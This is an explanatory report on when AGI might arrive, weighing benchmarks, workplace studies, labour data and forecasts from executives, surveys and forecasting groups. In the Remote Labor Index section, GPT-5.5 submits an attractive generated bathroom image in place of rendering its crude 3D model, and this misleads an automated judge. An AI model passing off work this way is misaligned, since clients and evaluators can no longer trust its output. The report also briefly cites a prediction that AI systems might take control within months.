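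An AI system that could do AI research without human help might still not be AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding faster ways to train a model, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. A system could become superhuman at making training cheaper, and even improve itself at that task, while its successors were still poor at judging whether an accountant's client was telling the truth. The case for a very near AGI therefore also depends on AI researchers finding out how to teach skills that can't be scored automatically. METR's doubling isn't direct evidence that they will, because it was measured on well-specified tasks.

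## Evidence from paid work and the economy

If AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI requires, professionals would usually prefer its work to a colleague's in blind comparisons. Spending on work that a computer can do would soon fall on freelance marketplaces, because clients can switch to AI on the next job. Companies that used AI heavily would produce far more with the same staff. Profits, employment and national productivity would change later, once firms had reorganised. By 2026, professionals did often prefer the AI's work in blind comparisons of office documents, but the other effects were small or limited to a few places.

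### Two tests built from real jobs

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well models do paid work. It covers 44 high-earning, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client from a price list. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

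To grade a sample of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels, and picked the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of the time. By February 2026 the top score was 74 per cent, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

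Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score more than 50 per cent. If a share t of comparisons were ties, it would score (1 + t)/2. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of comparisons and tied 14 per cent, for a score of 74 per cent, compared with the 57 per cent expected from an equally good model. Excluding ties, the experts preferred its work 70 per cent of the time.

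The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, collected mostly by paying freelancers for past work. Each project has a brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, though the median cost was only $200. Three evaluators judged, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Some failures were crude, such as an 8-second video where the client had asked for 8 minutes.

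In July 2026 Import AI (2026) reported a new best score of 16.1 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for the same model.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
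| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Who grades | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators acting as clients |
| Best score in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest score found | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Better testing conditions explain part of the rise in RLI scores. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. But Claude Opus 4.8, a recent model, also had those advantages and scored 8.3 per cent. Fable 5 almost doubled that score, although with a larger budget ($150 per project against $50).

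If every attempt used the full $150 budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing, several times the median freelancer's price. Many attempts cost less, but the client would also have to find the acceptable ones.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on longer RLI projects than on shorter ones, so length probably doesn't explain their poor results, even though RLI projects take people four times as long. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This is a serious problem for extending METR's time horizons from software to freelance work in general.

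A third test, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, is also evidence against task length as the explanation. Its tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law take about two hours, yet Brand and Burnham put the best score in February 2026 at only 30 per cent. Its designers revised tasks to make them harder for models and mixed irrelevant files in with the relevant ones, as in a real office.

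The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval mainly tests research and writing, which language models do best. Most RLI projects require visual or audio work, which agents have to produce with professional software that they still operate badly. Many projects also have several parts, such as a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations, so errors compound as they do in closing the monthly books.

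GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each request contains all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depended on conversations with coworkers, private data, a company's own software or extensive unwritten knowledge. When they gave models less context, performance fell. If an accountant receives all the receipts and an exact description of the report her client wants, some of her hardest work has already been done. The RLI similarly excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

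GDPval's 74 per cent is therefore good evidence that a model can produce many office documents as well as a professional, but much weaker evidence that it could do the professional's job. It also provides little evidence about work outside these 44 occupations, which account for less than a third of US wages.

A high score is still worth a lot of money, because a model could greatly change an expert's job without being able to do it unsupervised. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the task herself if the draft isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes her seven hours and checking takes one. If she can use 47.6 per cent of drafts, she spends an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7, or 4.7 hours, per task. If she can use 74 per cent, she spends 2.8 hours and gets through two and a half times as much work as she would alone.

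An AI judge can't simply replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas humans passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, but the models are bad at using that kind of software.

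### AI in use at companies

The most detailed record of AI in daily use comes from an unnamed software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, the packages of code changes that programmers submit for approval. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

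AI may have caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same that month. They estimated that AI had raised output 1.46-fold at April 2026 levels of use. One alternative method gave an average gain of only about 14 per cent, though they think it understates an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose for themselves when to start using AI. Because the company was so keen on AI, He and colleagues advise treating their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

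Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that programmers had to undo did not rise, so quality probably didn't collapse, but slower damage could take years to appear. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. This fits METR's earlier trial, in which experienced developers on mature projects were slower with AI.

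The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the gain in pull requests did not come from people splitting their work into smaller ones, as a target set in pull requests tempts them to do. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But pull requests measure activity, and He and colleagues could not measure what the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

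The effects look smaller still across companies as a whole. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist, and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that most firms reported little measurable impact from AI. He described the results in a press release from Upwork (2026), a freelance marketplace he advises.

The survey is less damning than it looks, because competition can keep gains from showing up in profits. If every accountancy firm halves its costs and then cuts its fees to keep clients, the clients benefit and the firms' profits stay the same.

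Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This figure doesn't measure how much work people hand over to AI, because it counts someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email the same as a programmer whose agent writes all her code.

### Freelancers and young workers

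Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for AI replacing human workers because clients can switch easily. A client who needs a logo or a translation has no old computer system to convert and no employees to dismiss.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork across about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT came out. Clients also seemed to care less about who did the work. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

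A seven per cent fall is small if AI could already outperform most of these freelancers. But demand for freelancers is an imperfect measure of what they still do themselves, because many now use AI, and cheaper work attracts more clients. Upwork reports that contracts for creative work with generative AI rose by 90 per cent in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent, which implies that total spending rose by about 65 per cent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from the message that AI creates work for freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang's data also end in March 2026, before the RLI's best score quadrupled.

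The most disputed evidence from ordinary employment concerns people aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of this age group in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs.

Other economists doubt that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed little since then, and that the changes it found had begun earlier. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' reports of chatbot use to their employment records and found no significant effect on pay or hours through 2024.

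The Stanford researchers compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firms, and the gap remained. This controls for a downturn across a whole company, but not for one that affects young programmers everywhere. All three studies cover a period before most firms had agents, so none can show how large the effect was in 2026. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times, roughly as He and colleagues compared developers, would be more informative.

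Even if AI caused the entire gap, employers might be using it only for the simpler tasks they used to give beginners. Or the gap might be the start of a larger effect, because a firm can stop hiring graduates long before it dismisses experienced staff. If so, the effect should spread to older workers in the same jobs.

### Revenue

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than AI's measured effects on their customers. Stanford HAI reports that revenue at the leading companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting $2 billion a month in revenue.

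Customers are unlikely to keep spending this much on something useless, though some of the money may be going on experiments. But sales on this scale don't require a general system. If four million programmers each paid $500 a month for a coding agent, its developer would take in the same $2 billion a month, even if the agent could do nothing else.

Revenue can also understate what AI does. A system that replaced a $5,000-a-month bookkeeper for $50 a month would earn 1 per cent of the wages it displaced. Economists try to measure some of the missing value as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. Stanford HAI puts the US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year by early 2026, roughly half a per cent of US GDP.

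### Weak capability or slow diffusion

Nearly all of the figures for firms and employment are consistent with AI being unable to do most jobs yet, but also with AI being able to do them and firms being slow to use it. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and institutions diffusion, and for some earlier technologies it took decades.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that existing AI could outperform people at most paid work. She also thinks a survey like Bloom's had a 90 per cent chance of finding little impact if AI is too weak, and an 80 per cent chance if AI is strong but firms are slow. After seeing his result, she should lower her 30 per cent to 28. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also produce a small change. A weak effect on firms is therefore only slight evidence against the claim that AI is already highly capable. The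 size of the effect matters more to a government planning unemployment insurance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can wait for observed effects such as displacement, while safety and security measures should respond to capability.

The company that He and colleagues studied probably shows both problems. Its developers needed about nine months of use to double their output, even with unlimited budgets and pressure from management, so some of the delay elsewhere surely comes from people learning to use the tools. They were also still using little AI by the standards of the people who build it. The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, while by October the median OpenAI researcher was using nearly three times that amount of AI in a single day, at list prices. The weak results in older code look more like a limit on what the tools could do, although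 the newer code also used more modern technology.

New firms could help distinguish slow diffusion from limits on what AI can do. An accountancy practice that two partners start in 2027 has no old ledgers to convert and no staff to retrain, and the partners can sign whatever the law requires a person to sign. If AI can do the rest, practices like this should take clients from established firms without hiring many accountants. Slow diffusion would be a weak explanation if they had to hire at the usual rate as they grew. It would also be a weak explanation if AI companies, which have the best models, the most enthusiasm and nobody to persuade, kept recruiting accountants, lawyers and sales staff in the usual numbers for each dollar of revenue.

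Surveys could also ask firms why they don't use AI for a given job. A firm may have tried it for three months and found that the books were wrong, which is evidence about capability, or its insurer may not allow it, which is evidence about diffusion. An adoption rate alone doesn't separate these reasons.

If AI is capable but adoption is slow, the firms that use it most should pull far ahead, and firms that copy them should make similar gains. If AI is too weak, even the heaviest users' gains should level off once they have handed over everything it can do. He and his colleagues had seen no levelling off by nine months, but that is too short a time to tell which explanation is right.

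The RLI avoids most of the diffusion problem because the testers put the AI to work themselves, with the software installed and the brief ready. Its 15.8 per cent is fairly direct evidence that AI could not yet replace most freelancers on this kind of project in mid-2026. If that score reached 80 per cent, for less than freelancers charge, and spending on the same kinds of project on Upwork hardly changed over the following year, slow diffusion would be the more likely explanation. A rapid fall in spending would suggest that clients had been waiting for AI good enough to use.

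## Dates given by company leaders, researchers and forecasters

Few people can work out a date for AGI from benchmark scores, trend lines and employment figures, so most rely on other people's dates. In late 2026, those dates ranged from the end of that year (Sam Altman) to 2050 or later (a panel of experts). Some of the people giving dates had seen unreleased models, some needed to raise money for their companies, and hardly any two were predicting the same event.

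### Predictions by company leaders

Heath interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME in August 2026 (*Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). Altman said OpenAI had not built AGI yet but would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, thought the company was about 80 per cent of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which reports both statements, points out that nobody has a scale for measuring that percentage.

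Altman made himself the judge of whether his prediction comes true. He had also said on a podcast in late 2025 that OpenAI had already built AGI. He stressed to Heath the ability to invent new things, which isn't part of the Charter's definition. A system that proved new theorems but couldn't close a company's books would have that ability and still not meet the Charter's definition.

On December 1, Altman told an Amazon conference that AI would keep accelerating through 2027. He also said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's report on the talk (2026) includes no date for AGI.

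The table lists some well-known predictions by company leaders.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025, within two years | April 2026 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 per cent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
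| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI with all human cognitive capabilities in three to five years | 2030 | Open |
| Altman, August 2026 | A system he considers AGI, in 2026 | End of 2026 | Open |

Musk keeps pushing back his predicted date. In January 2026 he said at Davos that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or of 2027 at the latest. In April 2024 he had predicted it would take about as long. His definition is much stricter than most. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, and "smarter than the smartest human" is an example. Yet a few weeks before his April 2024 prediction, Musk had sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4 was already AGI.

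Amodei's date for AI-written code was wrong even at his own company, which was trying hard to prove him right. By Anthropic's count, Claude's share of the company's code was still only about 80 per cent in May 2026, fourteen months after he spoke. But a forecast that it would stay below 20 per cent would have been much further off.

A forecast given in years from now is hard to interpret without knowing when it was made. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) lists Hassabis's "probably 3–5 years away" without saying when he said it. Counted from January 2025, that means 2028 to 2030, but a reader who assumed he said it in March 2026 would get 2029 to 2031.

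DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg has changed his forecast the least. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AGI around 2028, and in a 2023 interview he still put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at 50%. He made the first forecast when DeepMind was a small start-up and language models could barely write a sentence. His consistency doesn't show that the forecast is right, because 2028 hasn't arrived yet.

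Microsoft's Satya Nadella gives no date. His test for AGI is 10 per cent growth in the world economy, which would probably happen years after AI became capable of producing it. In autumn 2026, Google's leaders talked more about AI accelerating its own development than about AGI. therandomarchivist quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected AI to speed up Google's work on its models further over the next twelve months.

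### What leaders know and what they gain

Leaders' one clear advantage over everyone else is that they see models before release. How much that should count depends on how early they see them. If a chief executive sees a model six months early and time horizons double every four months, she is one and a half doublings ahead of the public. That might justify a date six months earlier than an outsider's, or a year earlier if the new model shows that progress has sped up. A six-month lead can't explain a gap of twenty years. For that, she would need to know of a new method that removes an obstacle outsiders still consider serious, such as the lack of continual learning.

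A company leader could have reasons to shade a forecast in either direction. The more obvious incentives are financial and favor a near date. A company that loses money can raise more if investors think an enormous payoff is close, and a researcher with several job offers may pick the laboratory that seems about to make history. But a near date also gives legislators a reason to act quickly, and if a model later does serious harm, a plaintiff can quote the chief executive's own warnings in court. Until April 2026, OpenAI also risked a dispute with Microsoft if it declared AGI.

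Company leaders' forecasts can also be sincere and still be poor evidence. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join a company that is trying to build it, so this view would be common at such companies even if nobody had learned anything about AGI's timing from working there.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar divide among people who don't have to raise money. They interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most agreed that agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that explosive growth would follow. Staff may know more than academics, or laboratories may hire people who were already less sceptical. Comparing the same people's forecasts before, during and after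 their time at a laboratory would help distinguish these explanations.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. When he left, he was prepared to lose his equity rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He still gives some of the nearest dates of any prominent forecaster, and a wish to raise OpenAI's valuation can't be the reason. But he now runs an organisation known for near dates, which gives him a different incentive to predict them.

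### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people with less at stake. The research group AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which would exist once unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

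AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10 per cent) replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It analysed 1,580 answers after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
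|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years. All three revisions were towards earlier dates, a warning sign that researchers may be reacting too slowly to new evidence. If they could predict that next year's evidence would make them expect HLMI sooner, they should already expect it sooner. Three revisions in one direction don't prove that they react too slowly, since one surprise, such as ChatGPT, can change everyone's forecast at once. The last answers came before GPT-5, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, so the 2042 figure is weak evidence of what researchers thought by late 2026.

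The low response rate matters less if those who replied resemble those who didn't. AI Impacts checked this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. A larger problem is who was sent the survey. AI Impacts thinks researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less at these venues than they used to. Given what Field and colleagues found, including more of these researchers would probably make the date earlier.

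The 2042 figure also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent. AI Impacts fits a curve through them, averages everyone's curves, and finds the year in which the average passes 50 per cent. If half the respondents were certain of HLMI by 2030 and the rest were certain that it wouldn't come before 2060, the average would stay at 50 per cent for thirty years, and a date of 2042 would match nobody's opinion. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends publishing the range of answers for this reason.

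### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the dates for a 50% chance were 2116 for full automation and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a gap of 69 years. In the latest round, they were 2098 and 2042, a gap of 56 years.

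The gap makes little sense if one takes the answers literally. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, and told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. That conflicts with the explanation from Sarma and colleagues, who say the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

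The order of the questions may better explain why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for machines doing "every task". Those asked about all occupations first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a midwife or a judge may find full automation harder to imagine than someone who has read only "every task". Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear.

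Asking for the year in which the chance reaches 50 per cent also produces earlier dates than asking for the chance within a fixed number of years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects shift dates by 10 to 15 years for the same definition. The five-year shift between the last two surveys is smaller than that, but it is still informative because the wording stayed the same.

A newer and much smaller survey gives far earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It found that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years. In total, 47 per cent thought AGI already existed or would within two years, and 66 per cent thought it would within five, so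 the middle respondent expected AGI by about 2031.

Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is far easier than beating everybody at every task, including physical ones, so the earlier date doesn't mean researchers had moved their forecast forward by eleven years since 2024. Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample, the 22.3 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. Respondents were also less confident in current methods than their dates suggest, since 52.4 per cent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

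### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts new questions to a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026 it asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert gave a date of 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

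Because of that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5/0.8). If the conditional chance rose in a straight line from 50 per cent in 2050 to 100 per cent in 2100, that would happen in about 2062. This conversion is rough, because the middle answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

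The panel is also predicting its own future opinion. This gives the question a clear way to resolve, but it can make the forecast date later, because a majority might take several years to accept that a system qualifies. This kind of question caused confusion when the institute launched the panel. The institute asked what share of panellists would later choose each of several scenarios, then reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of those scenarios. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 20 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid. She would then answer 20 per cent for the rapid scenario, though she thinks it has no chance of happening. The institute corrected its report, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

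On another question, the panel's median forecasts have already proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest 80 per cent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a value of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

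Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of the year takes 1.2 doublings, or one every 216 days. That is slower than METR's trend since 2019 and less than half as fast as its trend since 2024. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown or given little weight to the recent trend. They gave 2030 as the year by which a model was as likely as not to reach 8 hours at 80 per cent success, and superforecasters gave 2028. Mythos Preview was only one doubling short of 8 hours.

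### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. Its two main AGI questions each define AGI by a list of tests that a single system has to pass.

To count as "weakly general AI", a system has to convince judges in a text-only Turing test that it is human and answer at least 90 per cent of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns. It also has to reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams, and explore every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play. For the "first general AI system", the Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges try to expose the machine and may use images and sound. The system also has to answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and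 assemble a detailed model car from its instructions.

On July 26, 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker question, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, with about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts for thresholds of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. After that, the forecast dates stopped getting closer. The stronger question's median was 2031 in March 2025, according to Benjamin Todd, and about November 2033 by early 2026, according to ABC Money. By July it had moved only part of the way back.

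Precise tests make the questions easy to settle, but they also make the forecast dates less relevant to what most readers want to know. A forecaster who thinks that AI will do all office work by 2029 but that no robot will build the model car until 2033 should answer 2033. On the weaker question, frontier models can almost certainly pass the SAT mathematics and pronoun tests, but somebody has to train a system on fewer than ten SAT exams and then run the other tests on that same system, which a company has little reason to do. Part of the wait until 2028 may therefore be the time forecasters expect to pass before anyone tries.

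### How AI Futures produces a date

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another co-author, explains that 2027 was the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median was already 2028. The others had later medians, some in the early 2030s. Many readers nevertheless took the year in the title for the group's best estimate.

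The group now uses a computer model to forecast when AI will reach stages on the way to general AI. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. An AI that dominates top experts is better than they are at virtually all cognitive tasks and could do all white-collar work.

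The original method for estimating when the automated coder will arrive starts from METR's time horizons. The model relates them to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A forecaster then chooses how long the horizon has to be before AI can replace the engineers, and the model projects effective compute forward until it reaches the level that corresponds to that horizon. The projection includes AI's help with AI research.

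Forecasts depend heavily on the required horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of work at 80 per cent success to one year, mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to one of three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Going to one year takes 10.4 doublings, or about 42 months at the new rate.

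Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Without his assumption that growth will speed up, it would be more than a year later, in autumn 2029, which is 42 months from April 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people disagree strongly about that assumption. They also don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

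In August they therefore adopted a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, they extrapolate u − 1, because u is 1 when AI doesn't help at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that u is 1.5 today, u − 1 doubles every six months, and an automated coder corresponds to u = 10. Then u − 1 has to grow from 0.5 to 9, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 25 months. This method avoids the problem of infinite horizons. But it depends on knowing u, and METR's trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster.

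| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 (the model's main estimate) |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 (the model's main estimate) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

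The first two rows come from 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed AI would contribute less to research before then. Others had also lengthened their timelines. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, attributed this to people noticing how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Within a year, AI Futures Project had returned to a forecast of 2027.

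### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

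They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

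Adding METR's result to the model this way gives the earliest date and is the most questionable step. When a forecaster sees a result she thought had a 4 per cent chance, either her model or the measurement is wrong. METR's own range was wide, and its estimate was lower when it included models from all developers. If METR had a 60 per cent chance of reporting a figure like this when the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10 per cent chance when it was lower, the probability that the speed-up is really that large would rise fivefold from 4 per cent, but only to 20 per cent (0.024/(0.024 + 0.096)).

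A possible defence of the forecast is that extending Anthropic's figures or the speed-ups that staff report still gives dates in late 2027 and mid-2028 without the model. The paper also reports that the model gives a later date if its runs must additionally match a smaller speed-up in May. But METR's estimate and the figures on how much research AI does both rely on Anthropic's data, so the methods could share the same errors.

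*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. In the post, thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". He thinks many forecasters were making changes they should have made months earlier, and worries that some have now gone too far. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in November that progress was about to become very rapid and that AI systems might take control within 6 to 12 months.

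### Comparing the dates

The main dates refer to different events under different conditions.

| Source | Event | Date | Condition or complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A system he considers AGI | End of 2026 | He is the judge |
| AI Futures | AI researchers replace human ones | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests | October 2032 | One test needs a robot |
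| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Includes physical work; answers from 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AI beats top-tenth professionals in office work | 2050 | Assumes this happens by 2100 |

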